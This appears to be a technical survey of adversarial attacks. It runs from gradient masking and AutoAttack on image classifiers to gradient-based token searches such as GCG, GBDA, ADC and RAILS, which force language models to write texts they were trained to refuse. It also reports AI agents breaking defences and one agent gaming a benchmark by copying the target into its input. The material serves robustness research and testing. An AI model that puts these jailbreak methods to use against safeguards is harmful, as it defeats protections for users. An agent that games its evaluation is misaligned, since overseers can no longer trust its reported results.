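Carlini and Wagner developed their attack partly to test defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent. Training with this defence makes a network's raw scores about 100 times larger. If the correct label's lead over its only rival grows from 5 to 500, the rival's probability falls from 0.7 percent to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so a search that relies on it stops. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the raw scores instead of the probabilities, and it succeeded on every image.

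This is an example of gradient masking, in which failing inputs exist nearby but the gradients don't help find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause it and a remedy for each.

A defence may include an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding each pixel to one of a few levels. This creates the same plateaus as a comparison in a program. An attacker can run the real operation on the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass only. If the operation barely changes the image, the approximation can be "output equals input". In the cases Athalye and colleagues describe, using the approximation in both directions worked far less well or not at all, because the search was attacking a different classifier.

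Other defences alter the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient from one run may not apply to the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many random alterations. Others pass the image through a long loop of calculations, and the gradient shrinks toward zero or grows out of control as it is computed backward through the loop. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching over new variables that always produce images the loop leaves unchanged.

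Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms that should make a tester suspicious:

| Symptom | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One step finds more failures than many steps | Many steps can correct the errors of the first |
| A gradient-free search beats a gradient search | The gradient search has more information |
| Random sampling finds failures that the gradient search misses | A working gradient should lead to them |
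| Some images resist even with no limit on the change | The search could replace the whole image |
| A much larger limit produces no more failures | It allows everything the smaller limit allowed, and more |

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0 and 9 percent, and one partly, reducing it to 55 percent. They tested these seven without the adversarial training that some of them also used. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and their accuracies under attack were 47 and 15 percent, so a network can have informative gradients and still be easy to fool.

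### AutoAttack

Designers of defences often tested them using PGD with settings they chose themselves. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75 percent of recent steps raised the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.

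One of these two raises the usual training loss. The other uses a form of the difference of logits ratio, which in its basic version is

DLR = −(score of correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If "cat" scores 4.1, "dog" 3.6 and "fox" 1.6, this gives −(4.1 − 3.6)/(4.1 − 1.6) = −0.2. Multiplying every score by 100 still gives −0.2, so a defence cannot hide the gradient by inflating its scores the way defensive distillation did.

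Mądry and colleagues had conjectured that no other gradient-based search would do much better than PGD. Croce and Hein's comparison on 43 networks suggests that whether this holds depends on the loss. With the usual loss, average accuracy under attack was 54.8 percent for the best fixed-step PGD and 54.0 percent for Auto-PGD. With the difference of logits ratio, it fell to 50.5 and 48.5 percent. Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than adjusting the step size did.

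The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients and looks for the closest point where the label changes. The fourth, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), needs only the classifier's scores. It starts by adding random vertical stripes to the image, with each colour value moved up or down by ε. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour channel within the square to one end of its allowed range, and runs the classifier. It keeps the new square if the margin falls and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

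AutoAttack includes Square Attack, a gradient-free search, because gradient masking can defeat its other three attacks all at once. Estimating the gradient by finite differences would not help, since a tiny change to the input on a plateau leaves the score unchanged. Square Attack makes large jumps and compares the scores before and after, so it can cross a plateau narrower than its jumps. If it outperforms the gradient attacks, that is also evidence of masking.

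Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower on 13 classifiers. AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on a classifier's accuracy under attack, because a better search might find more failures. A lower limit requires a proof that no failing input exists within the allowed range.

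### Image robustness and automated attacks since 2025

AutoAttack is still the usual test. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it widely accepted and draws on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. RobustBench listed 98 networks for CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 and 30 for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, at 4/255. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

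Robust classifiers remain much less accurate under attack than on ordinary images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench on 1,000 images with a perturbation limit of 4/255. One of them classified 75.0 percent of unaltered images correctly, 56.1 percent after 100 steps of PGD and 53.6 percent after AutoAttack. Across 11 of these classifiers, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, a difference that can change close rankings. One network was 2.4 points ahead of another under PGD but 0.7 points behind it under AutoAttack, although 0.7 points is only seven images.

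Robustness to one kind of change may not extend to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths and found that, in the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. Testing with a fixed limit on the size of the change also doesn't show how robustness varies with that size. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes evaluating networks with a group of attacks that look for the smallest successful change, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does.

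Standard attacks do not adapt to unusual defences, so experts have traditionally adapted them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents could do this. They collected 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images within a set limit. It succeeded if it reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original value.

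The agent worked in four stages: run the defended classifier, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent model, it completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 published defences, respectively. Most failures happened before the agent tried any attack. The gradients it obtained were sometimes useless. In one case, it replaced an operation that had no derivative with an invented gradient based on the sum of the pixels.

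The simplified defences gave a misleading picture of this ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the published defences. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

These scores date from March 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then. By 2026, the agents in the *Claudini* study were devising new attack algorithms for language models. Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free search alone can often break a defence, though white-box attacks often do better. An agent using gradient-free search could skip the work of making the classifier differentiable.

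## Gradient search on text tokens

Rounding barely affects an image, but with text it can undo a gradient step completely.

A toy model with a harmless target shows why. Suppose we want a language model to answer in German, and we may change one token of the prompt. Each embedding has only two numbers, and the loss for an embedding e = (e₁, e₂) is

L(e) = e₁ − 2e₂ + ½(e₁² + e₂²)

The vocabulary has three tokens: "lamp" at (0, 0), "river" at (2, 3) and "chalk" at (−1, 1). The search starts at "lamp", where the loss is 0 and the gradient is (1, −2). A step of size 0.1 against the gradient leads to (−0.1, 0.2) and lowers the loss to −0.475, but no token has that embedding and the nearest one is still "lamp". If the search rounds to the nearest token after every such step, it never leaves "lamp". A step size of 1 would take it to (−1, 2), where the loss reaches its minimum of −2.5, but no token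 has that embedding either.

Some methods stay on real tokens and use gradients "only as guidance", as Ciosek and colleagues put it, about which replacements to try. Others search the space between tokens and return to real tokens later.

### The token-swap estimate

Close to the current embedding, the loss is roughly linear, so

L(e_new) ≈ L(e_old) + g · (e_new − e_old)

Here g is the gradient at the current embedding, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The last term, the token-swap estimate, approximates the change in loss from replacing the old token with the new one. For "river" it is 1 × 2 + (−2) × 3 = −4, and for "chalk" it is 1 × (−1) + (−2) × 1 = −3.

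| Replacement for "lamp" | Token-swap estimate | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| "river" (2, 3) | −4 | +2.5 |
| "chalk" (−1, 1) | −3 | −2 |

The estimate ranks "river" above "chalk", but choosing "river" would increase the loss. The estimate leaves out the loss's quadratic term, half the squared length of e, which adds 6.5 for "river" and only 1 for "chalk". Running the model on both candidates shows that "chalk" gives the lower loss, so the search picks it.

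*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao et al., 2017) used this estimate to attack classifiers that read text one character at a time. It represents each character as a one-hot vector, so replacing character a with character b changes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's from 0 to 1. The estimated change is therefore the gradient's entry for b minus its entry for a. This equals the estimate from the embedding version, because the one-hot gradient's entry for any token is the dot product of the embedding gradient and that token's embedding.

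One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible character replacement. Without the gradient, scoring every single-character replacement in a 200-character text with a 70-symbol alphabet would take 13,800 forward passes. HotFlip also handles insertions and deletions by treating each as a series of replacements that shift the later characters by one position.

HotFlip combines several changes using a beam search, which keeps the best few partial solutions at each step. It adds up the estimates along each sequence of changes, recomputing the gradient after each change. The search was tested on a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics, with a beam of ten and a limit of 10 percent of the characters changed. It made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90 percent confidence on more than 90 percent of the stories. When a wrong label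 with more than 50 percent confidence counted as a success, the search changed an average of 4.18 percent of the characters. In one story, changing the last letter of "mood" switched the label from World to Science and Technology.

The altered stories affected human readers much less, lowering their median accuracy only from 87.49 to 85.71 percent. Replacing whole words is more likely to change the meaning of a text. For example, swapping "good" for "bad" in a film review ought to change the classifier's answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original, and they excluded common function words. Under these rules, one or two replacements fooled a sentiment classifier on only 2 percent of the reviews it had classified correctly.

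The HotFlip paper also compared two kinds of adversarial training. HotFlip's success rate against the undefended news classifier was 98.16 percent. Training on slightly shifted embeddings, which did not correspond to real text, lowered it to 87.43 percent, and training on HotFlip's altered texts lowered it to 69.32 percent. The second method had an advantage because it trained the classifier on much the same attack that later tested it, although the test used a stronger version.

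### AutoPrompt checks a shortlist

HotFlip ranks changes by their estimates alone, so it would have chosen "river". In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) added exact evaluation. They wanted to find out what a language model knows rather than make it fail. They looked for a few extra tokens that, placed after any film review, would make a model fill in a blank with a word matching the review's sentiment.

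AutoPrompt works on one position at a time. It ranks the whole vocabulary by the token-swap estimate, runs the model on the top k candidates (10 or 100 in the sentiment experiments) and keeps the one that makes the correct answers most likely. It computes the estimates on one batch of reviews and the exact scores on another, so it is less likely to choose a token that suits only the first batch.

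The resulting prompts beat one the researchers had written by hand, raising accuracy on the test reviews from 85.2 to 91.4 percent with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and from 63.2 to 82.3 percent with the older BERT. The best prompt for RoBERTa was a meaningless string that included "atmosphere", "alot" and "Clone". The search can produce such strings because nothing in its objective rewards readable text.

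### GCG step by step

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced, makes what looks like a small change to AutoPrompt. It considers replacements at every position in each step. The objective is usually the token-forcing loss, and the search may change a block of tokens, typically at the end of the prompt. With the default settings, a step goes as follows:

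1. Run the model forward and backward on the current prompt to get the gradient for every vocabulary token at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random, each time choosing a position and then a token from its shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 altered prompts and compute their exact losses.
5. Make the altered prompt with the lowest loss the current prompt, and start again.

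The ranking in step 2 can omit the old token's part of the estimate because that part is the same for every candidate at a given position. HotFlip compares estimates across positions, so it has to include that part.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 20 positions allow about 640,000 single-token swaps. The shortlists reduce these to 5,120, from which the search draws 512 at random. Because the draws are independent, about 25 of the 512 will be repeats on average. A full search of 500 steps evaluates 256,000 altered prompts. Testing all 640,000 swaps exactly would take 2.5 times that many runs for a single step.

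GCG spends most of its computation on exact evaluation and uses the gradient to choose which token swaps to evaluate. The gradient's estimates are rough enough to need checking. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) found that, in a search on a different kind of model, the swap the gradient ranked first was the best one only 9 percent of the time.

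In step 5, GCG picks the best of the 512 altered prompts without comparing them to the current prompt, so it moves even if all of them are worse. The loss can therefore go up, and it helps to save the best prompt found so far. Accepting a worse prompt also means GCG can move away from a prompt that no single swap improves. Su and colleagues describe a version of HotFlip that moves only when the loss falls, which can keep testing the same candidates forever. Their own method also never moves to a worse text, but after a failed step it tries the next-ranked tokens at each position instead of repeating the top ones.

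Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt on 100 target texts that the models had been trained not to write. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, GCG produced the exact text 88 percent of the time and AutoPrompt 25 percent. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 57 percent for GCG and 3 percent for AutoPrompt. Both methods used 20 tokens, 500 steps and batches of 512, so Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to GCG's choice among all positions.

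The comparison may also have favoured GCG because it tested more different swaps. AutoPrompt used the same shortlist of 256 tokens but considered only one position per step, so its 512 runs could test at most 256 different swaps. If it drew them at random, as GCG does, it would have tested about 221 different swaps per step, compared with about 487 for GCG. Some of GCG's advantage could therefore come from using fewer runs on repeats.

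The same procedure works with any objective that has a gradient. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) used it to make models answer in German. Akar first computed a steering vector, the average difference between a model's internal activations on German and English versions of the same texts. Adding this vector to the activations during a run makes the model answer in German. Akar then searched for a string of tokens that would produce similar activations when added to an ordinary prompt, using the squared difference as the loss. The resulting strings reproduced the effect almost perfectly and often worked on new prompts and other models.

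Akar also ran the search on a "soft" suffix, a series of vectors that need not match any tokens, to see how much the restriction to real tokens limited the search. Gradient descent can adjust these vectors freely, but a search for usable text must eventually convert them back into tokens.

### Relaxing tokens into mixtures

A common way to make text continuous is to replace each token with a weighted mixture of tokens. If a position is 70 percent "river" and 30 percent "chalk", its embedding is 0.7 × (2, 3) + 0.3 × (−1, 1) = (1.1, 2.4). The weights can change smoothly, and a weight of 100 percent on one token gives that token's embedding. The search can then use ordinary gradient descent on the weights and change every position at once, whereas GCG changes one token per step.

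Replacing each mixture with a single token at the end of the search can raise the loss. Suppose the toy vocabulary also contained "north" at (−3, 2) and "spoon" at (1, 2). An equal mixture puts both tokens in the same position and has the embedding (−1, 2), where the loss reaches its minimum of −2.5. Either token alone has a loss of −0.5, so rounding the mixture to one of them loses most of the gain.

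In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce this error by making the mixtures resemble single tokens during the search. Their method, GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), stores a score for every token at every position. It adds random noise to the scores and converts them into weights. A "temperature" controls how evenly the weight is spread. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 after the noise is added, their weights are 73 and 27 percent at a temperature of 1, but the first token gets more than 99.99 percent at a temperature of 0.1.

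After the search, GBDA draws real tokens according to the scores and runs the model on the resulting text. Guo and colleagues warn that some texts may not be failures even when the relaxed loss is low, so they keep drawing until one makes the model fail or they reach a limit. On the same news topics that HotFlip used, GBDA lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 95.1 to 2.5 percent. Its objective also included terms for fluency and similarity to the original text, which are easy to add when every term has a gradient. GBDA can replace tokens but, as *SPARTA* (2025) notes, has no simple way to insert or delete them.

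GBDA did badly at making a language model write a particular text. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, it never produced an exact match on either model. Rounding errors plausibly do more harm here than in attacks on classifiers, because the model must get every token of a long target text right, whereas a classifier can be wrong in many ways. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point to another weakness in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*. A low temperature makes each random draw close to a single token, but the underlying scores may still be spread over many tokens, so different draws can give quite different texts.

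### Keeping the mixtures sparse

Geisler and colleagues adjust the weights directly, without noise. After each gradient step, they project the weights at every position to the nearest set of non-negative values that add up to 1. This tends to set some tokens' weights to zero. If a step leaves three tokens with weights of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.2, the projection subtracts 0.15 from the first two and sets the third to zero, giving 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the weights are still too evenly spread, a second projection pushes them further toward a single token.

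At every step, the method also picks the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on the resulting text, and saves that text if its loss is the lowest so far. Rounding errors can still slow the search, but they can't distort the final loss, because it is measured on real text. In one example, the projections cut the number of tokens with nonzero weight from about 65,000 to about 10 per position.

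Geisler and colleagues report that their method matched GCG's results in as little as a tenth of the time. On Vicuna-7B, it made 28.2 steps per second and GCG made 0.3, although each GCG step tests hundreds of texts. They also ran their method on 25 prompts at once and divided the time among them, so the speed advantage applies mainly to testing many prompts. The second projection may not matter much, since adding it lowered the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, a difference smaller than either figure's standard error. Most of the improvement over GBDA came from the basic choice of relaxation.

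Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, likewise found that the loss rose sharply when they rounded unrestricted mixtures. Their solution is to limit how many tokens each mixture may contain and to tighten the limit as the search progresses. The limit is

S = exp(number of target tokens the model still gets wrong)

With 11 wrong tokens, S is about 60,000, which exceeds the size of a 32,000-token vocabulary, so the limit has no effect. S falls to 148 with 5 wrong tokens, about 7 with 2, and 1 with none, which leaves a single token at each position. The search can therefore explore freely at first and needs little rounding by the end.

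They also change the weights directly, whereas GBDA computes them from scores. In GBDA, the gradient for a token's score is proportional to the token's current weight, so once that weight has dropped to almost zero, the score barely changes and the token rarely returns. With direct updates, a discarded token can return if a later gradient step raises its weight.

A run of this method takes up to 5,000 steps from each of 16 random starting points. Hu and colleagues count three passes per step (one on the mixtures, one backward, and one to check the rounded text), for a total of 240,000. They say this is 93 percent of GCG's compute, which implies about 257,000 passes for GCG, in line with the count above. Their printed figure of 2.57 million for GCG appears to be an error.

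### Taking the gradient at real tokens

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduces PEZ, which keeps a continuous vector for each position but computes the gradient at the nearest real token. PEZ then applies that gradient to the continuous vector, so small steps add up even while the nearest token stays the same.

In the original toy vocabulary, rounding after every step left the search stuck at "lamp". PEZ moves its continuous vector by (−0.1, 0.2) each time, and after four steps the vector is at (−0.4, 0.8), which is closer to "chalk", the best token, than to "lamp". But the gradient at "chalk" is (0, −1), so the vector keeps moving upward, and after 30 steps the nearest token is "river", the worst of the three. The last token a PEZ search visits may therefore be a poor one. When *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) tested PEZ, it ran 3,000 steps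 and kept the prompt with the best score.

Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find short prompts that would make an image generator reproduce the content of a given picture. On one collection of pictures, prompts of 8 tokens reached a similarity score of 0.697. A specialized tool scored 0.707, but its prompts were about 77 tokens long and it needed a captioning model and a large bank of phrases. Unrestricted vectors scored only 0.408 because the search had optimized them on one model and they did not carry over to another. Restricting the search to real tokens can therefore help when the result has to work on more than one model.

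In tests by Zou et al., PEZ never made either language model write the exact target text, so it did no better than GBDA. Geisler et al. and Hu et al. later succeeded with continuous search, which suggests that continuous search itself was not the problem. Both of their methods check real text at every step and reduce the mixtures gradually.

### Searching for prompts and outputs together

The searches so far start with a known target text. An auditor may instead want any example of a kind of failure, such as a French prompt that a model continues in English. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) searches for the prompt x and the output o together, using a score φ(x, o) that is high when x looks French and o looks English.

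The model must also produce o when given x. Jones and colleagues assume it always writes the most likely next token, a rule that has no useful gradient. They replace it with a graded term and maximize

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. If the probability of the whole output exceeds 0.5, the model is certain to write it under this rule, because each token in it must then have a probability above 0.5 as well. In practice, the outputs they found often worked at much lower probabilities.

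The ARCA algorithm updates one token at a time, either in the prompt or in the output. When the token is in the output, the gradient in the ordinary token-swap estimate measures how the token affects the text after it, but not how likely the model is to write the token itself. For the last token of the output, the model's part of the gradient is therefore zero. ARCA computes the missing probabilities exactly, for every token in the vocabulary, with a single forward pass. It uses gradient estimates only for the rest of the objective, then evaluates the top candidates exactly.

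ARCA also averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current one, because, as Jones and colleagues note, first-order estimates get worse with distance. In the toy model, the gradients at "lamp", "river" and "chalk" are (1, −2), (3, 1) and (0, −1), which average to (1.33, −0.67). Scoring each token with this average gives 0 for "lamp", 0.67 for "river" and −2 for "chalk". This order is correct, whereas the gradient at "lamp" alone put "river" first.

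On GPT-2, a language model from 2019, ARCA consistently found more examples of the target behaviours than AutoPrompt or GBDA did. Many of the prompts that caused failures in GPT-2 caused similar failures in the larger GPT-3.

A person still needs to check high-scoring results. In one test, a search for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the name of a US senator returned "Florida governor", which GPT-2 completed with "Rick Scott". Jones and colleagues list this as a factual error, but Scott was governor of Florida until January 2019, so the association was probably correct in GPT-2's training text.

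*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes GBDA in connection with another kind of audit, a competition to find triggers that someone planted in a model.

### Finding glitch tokens

Some failures involve a single token. Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that a model handles so badly that it cannot even repeat them when asked, often because they hardly appeared in its training data. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for them by looking for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token, supply the beginning of the reply, and measure the entropy of its prediction for the next token:

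H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. If a model assigns 97 percent probability to one token and 1 percent to each of three others, the entropy is 0.17. If it assigns 25 percent to each of the four, the entropy is 1.39.

GlitchMiner starts from one token, computes the gradient of the entropy with respect to its embedding, and uses it to estimate the entropy of the 32 nearest untested tokens. It then runs the model on the 8 tokens with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest true entropy. Wu and colleagues search nearby tokens because the token-swap estimate is most accurate there. GCG applies the estimate to the whole vocabulary, where it is less accurate, and corrects the errors with a large batch of exact evaluations.

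The search uses uncertainty only to choose which tokens to test. A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it under three differently worded requests. If the model confidently replaced a token with another, its entropy would be low, so the search might test the original token late or not at all.

Across ten open models, the first 1,000 tokens GlitchMiner selected included an average of 612 glitch tokens, and the first 2,000 included 980. The second thousand therefore yielded 368, which suggests that the search finds many of the easier cases first. These totals were a little over 10 percent higher than those of the best earlier methods, which look for unusual patterns in the embeddings without using gradients. GlitchMiner introduced both the entropy objective and the gradient search, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the gradient.

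An exhaustive search is also practical here because there is only one position to fill. Testing every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary takes 32,000 runs for the first request and a few more to confirm the failures. That is an eighth of the runs in a default GCG search, and it would find every token that fails the test.

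## How much the token gradient contributes

A GCG step computes one gradient and then tests 512 altered prompts exactly, so its success could come from either part. The gradient may pick out the few swaps worth testing, or it may add little, in which case any search that tests 256,000 prompts and keeps the best ones would do about as well.

Dropping the gradient would save almost no computation. *Claudini* counts a backward pass as twice the computation of a forward pass, so one gradient is equivalent to three tests. Without it, a search could run 515 tests per step instead of 512 with the same computation. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) therefore tries to reduce the computation spent on tests by screening candidates with a smaller model.

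How much the gradient helps should depend on how rare good swaps are. Suppose 1 percent of possible swaps would lower the loss. A batch of 512 random swaps then has a 99.4 percent chance of containing at least one of them. If only 0.1 percent would lower the loss, the chance falls to 40 percent. It returns to 99.4 percent if the swaps are drawn from a gradient-based shortlist on which good swaps are ten times as common. Random testing may therefore be enough for easy targets, while the gradient should matter more for hard ones and late in a search, when few improvements are left.

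### Which swaps help

Cardoso and colleagues checked how well the gradient ranks individual swaps. These searches used ten-token prompts on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and an improvement meant a higher feature activation. For each of 50 features, they replayed GCG's best and worst runs and tested 64 swaps at every step, drawn from the 1,024 tokens the gradient ranked highest.

The improving swaps were spread almost evenly across those ranks, so a token near the top was hardly more likely to help than one near rank 1,000. But the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, because their tokens occasionally helped a great deal.

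This test cannot show whether the gradient beats chance, because it included only tokens that the gradient had already ranked in the top 0.4 percent of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000. Cardoso and colleagues also drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, and improvements were more common among the better-ranked tokens. The gradient therefore carries information about which tokens to try, even though it ranks tokens within the top 0.4 percent poorly.

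In a third test, they drew tokens that the model itself considered likely at each position. Many of the improvements had top gradient ranks, but another cluster had the worst ranks. That cluster was mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which the gradient systematically undervalues, so GCG would almost never test them.

One reason for such errors is distance, as with "river" in the toy model. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) describes a search for pairs of tokens with a chosen degree of similarity inside a model. In the model's earlier layers, picking the tokens with the most negative gradients did not reliably lower the loss, which the researchers compared to taking steps that are too large. They therefore considered only tokens whose gradients were below a limit, and cut the limit to a fifth whenever a swap didn't lower the loss enough.

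### Gradient search against beam search

BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack), which Sadasivan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses no gradient. It builds a prompt from left to right, keeping a set of partial prompts. At each step, it tries several of the model's likely next tokens for each partial prompt, scores the results, and keeps the best. A single forward pass both scores a prompt and supplies the probabilities for its next token.

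Cardoso and colleagues compared BEAST with GCG on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. GCG reached a higher activation on 56.4 percent of the features. It did better in the early layers, while BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. The two methods often failed on different features.

The gradient may have helped more than this narrow win suggests. In runs of about 80 seconds each, GCG scored at most 9,600 candidates, while BEAST scored up to 41,000. But BEAST also never revises a token after adding it, which is a disadvantage unrelated to gradients.

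ADAPT, the hybrid that Cardoso and colleagues propose, starts with a beam search and then improves the prompts by swapping tokens. On average, half of the swap rounds use the gradient and the other half use the model's predictions. ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4 percent of the features, BEAST on 84.0 percent, and EPO, a variant of GCG that favours fluent text, on 78.6 percent. Three raters examined the prompts for 60 features and found ADAPT's easier to interpret than GCG's.

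ADAPT differs from GCG in several ways at once, so these figures don't isolate the value of mixing the two kinds of swap. Its starting prompts may matter as much. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20 percent of the highest activation known from ordinary text. Starting from a prompt written by a language model led to a better result than starting from a random one in 62 percent of cases. ADAPT also keeps three groups of prompts separate, so that one early success does not crowd out the others. The gradient only helps find improvements to the current prompt, and such improvements may not be enough to turn a poor prompt into a good one.

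### Random targets at equal compute

The benchmark in *Claudini* uses targets of ten random tokens, which are hard to reach by luck. The search can choose 15 input tokens, and the input contains no other text. The benchmark covers 33 earlier methods and five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each attempt is limited to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, enough for roughly 280,000 forward passes through a 7-billion-parameter model, or 550 GCG steps. Methods that need no gradient use operations only for forward passes, so they can test slightly more prompts.

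These are some of the average losses with default settings:

| Method | Uses the gradient | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| I-GCG with LSGM (a GCG variant) | Yes | 3.23 |
| GCG | Yes | 4.43 |
| ADC (Hu and colleagues' shrinking mixtures) | Yes | 4.47 |
| AutoPrompt | Yes | 9.24 |
| LLS (a genetic algorithm) | No | 10.51 |
| GBDA | Yes | 11.01 |
| PEZ | Yes | 11.21 |
| PRS (random search) | No | 12.33 |
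| RAILS (random local search) | No | 13.01 |
| BEAST | No | 13.58 |
| BoN (random alterations) | No | 15.73 |
| COLD-Attack | Yes | 17.77 |

The 21 best entries all use gradients, and the best gradient-free method, LLS, ranks 22nd of 33. (*Claudini* classes BEAST as discrete rather than gradient-free, but BEAST needs only forward passes.) However, seven gradient methods rank below LLS, so a method that uses the gradient badly can do worse than blind mutation.

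GCG reached much lower losses than random search. The losses appear to be averages per target token, since the agents' published algorithm computes them that way. For Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the five models, guessing uniformly among its roughly 152,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.9. GCG reached 7.62, while RAILS and BEAST finished at 12.71 and 12.74, worse than uniform guessing.

The benchmark puts some methods at a disadvantage because it removes parts designed for jailbreaking, such as the handwritten prompt templates that PRS relies on. *Claudini* warns that a method with a low rank here may still work well in its intended setting. But this section is about how well methods lower a difficult loss without those parts, and gradient methods did much better at that.

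### What the agents' best method did

The AI agents in *Claudini* started from the 33 methods and their results. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the best method from Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.26 on targets not used during its development, which corresponds to a typical probability of 77 percent per target token. The researchers had tuned the settings of 25 earlier methods, with 100 trials for each. The tuned method with the lowest training loss reached 2.45 on those targets, or about 9 percent per token, and another tuned variant of GCG reached 2.24.

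The winning method used continuous relaxation, combining ADC with LSGM, which shrinks the gradient at the model's normalization layers so that the connections that skip parts of the network count for more. Another agent, Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination and reached 0.24.

This is good evidence for the gradient, because ADC's success cannot come from testing more candidates than GCG does. If each update of a mixture includes one test of real text, as Hu and colleagues describe, the gradient takes three quarters of ADC's computation, compared with under 1 percent of GCG's. ADC therefore tests only about a quarter as many real prompts as GCG for the same total computation.

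Averaged over the five models, the best agent-written methods had a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned baseline. But on Llama-2-7B, Opus's method did worse than GCG, with a loss of 4.49 compared with 4.15 for ordinary GCG and 3.05 for a tuned version.

Most of the agents' progress came from combining known methods and adjusting their settings. Without the library of earlier methods, Opus's best training loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape local minima. For example, one variant replaced tokens at random after a run had not improved for a set number of steps, and another first returned to the best state found so far. Their training losses were 0.37 and 0.90, so neither beat the simpler combination.

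GPT-5.5 instead copied the target into the starting input, which it could do because the input was allowed to be longer than the target. This made the model likely to repeat the target. The starting input led to a loss of 0.04 on unseen targets, better than any of the gradient methods achieved. The researchers excluded the result and told the agent not to use the trick, since they wanted better search algorithms.

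### Random search on easier targets

The cleanest test of how much the gradient contributes to GCG would draw the candidates at random and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) comes close to this. The core of their method, RAILS, swaps random tokens, measures the exact losses, and moves to the best prompt in the batch. They compared it with GCG on Llama-2-7B, using 20-token suffixes and 250,000 evaluations for each method. RAILS succeeded on 42 ± 4 percent of harmful requests and GCG on 45 ± 5 percent.

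On the random-token benchmark, RAILS and GCG were far apart on Llama-2-7B, at 11.11 and 4.15. The random targets are harder, which probably explains much of this difference. Many different swaps may make an ordinary opening such as "Sure, here is" more likely, and random draws can find some of them, but few swaps are likely to make ten unrelated tokens more probable at once.

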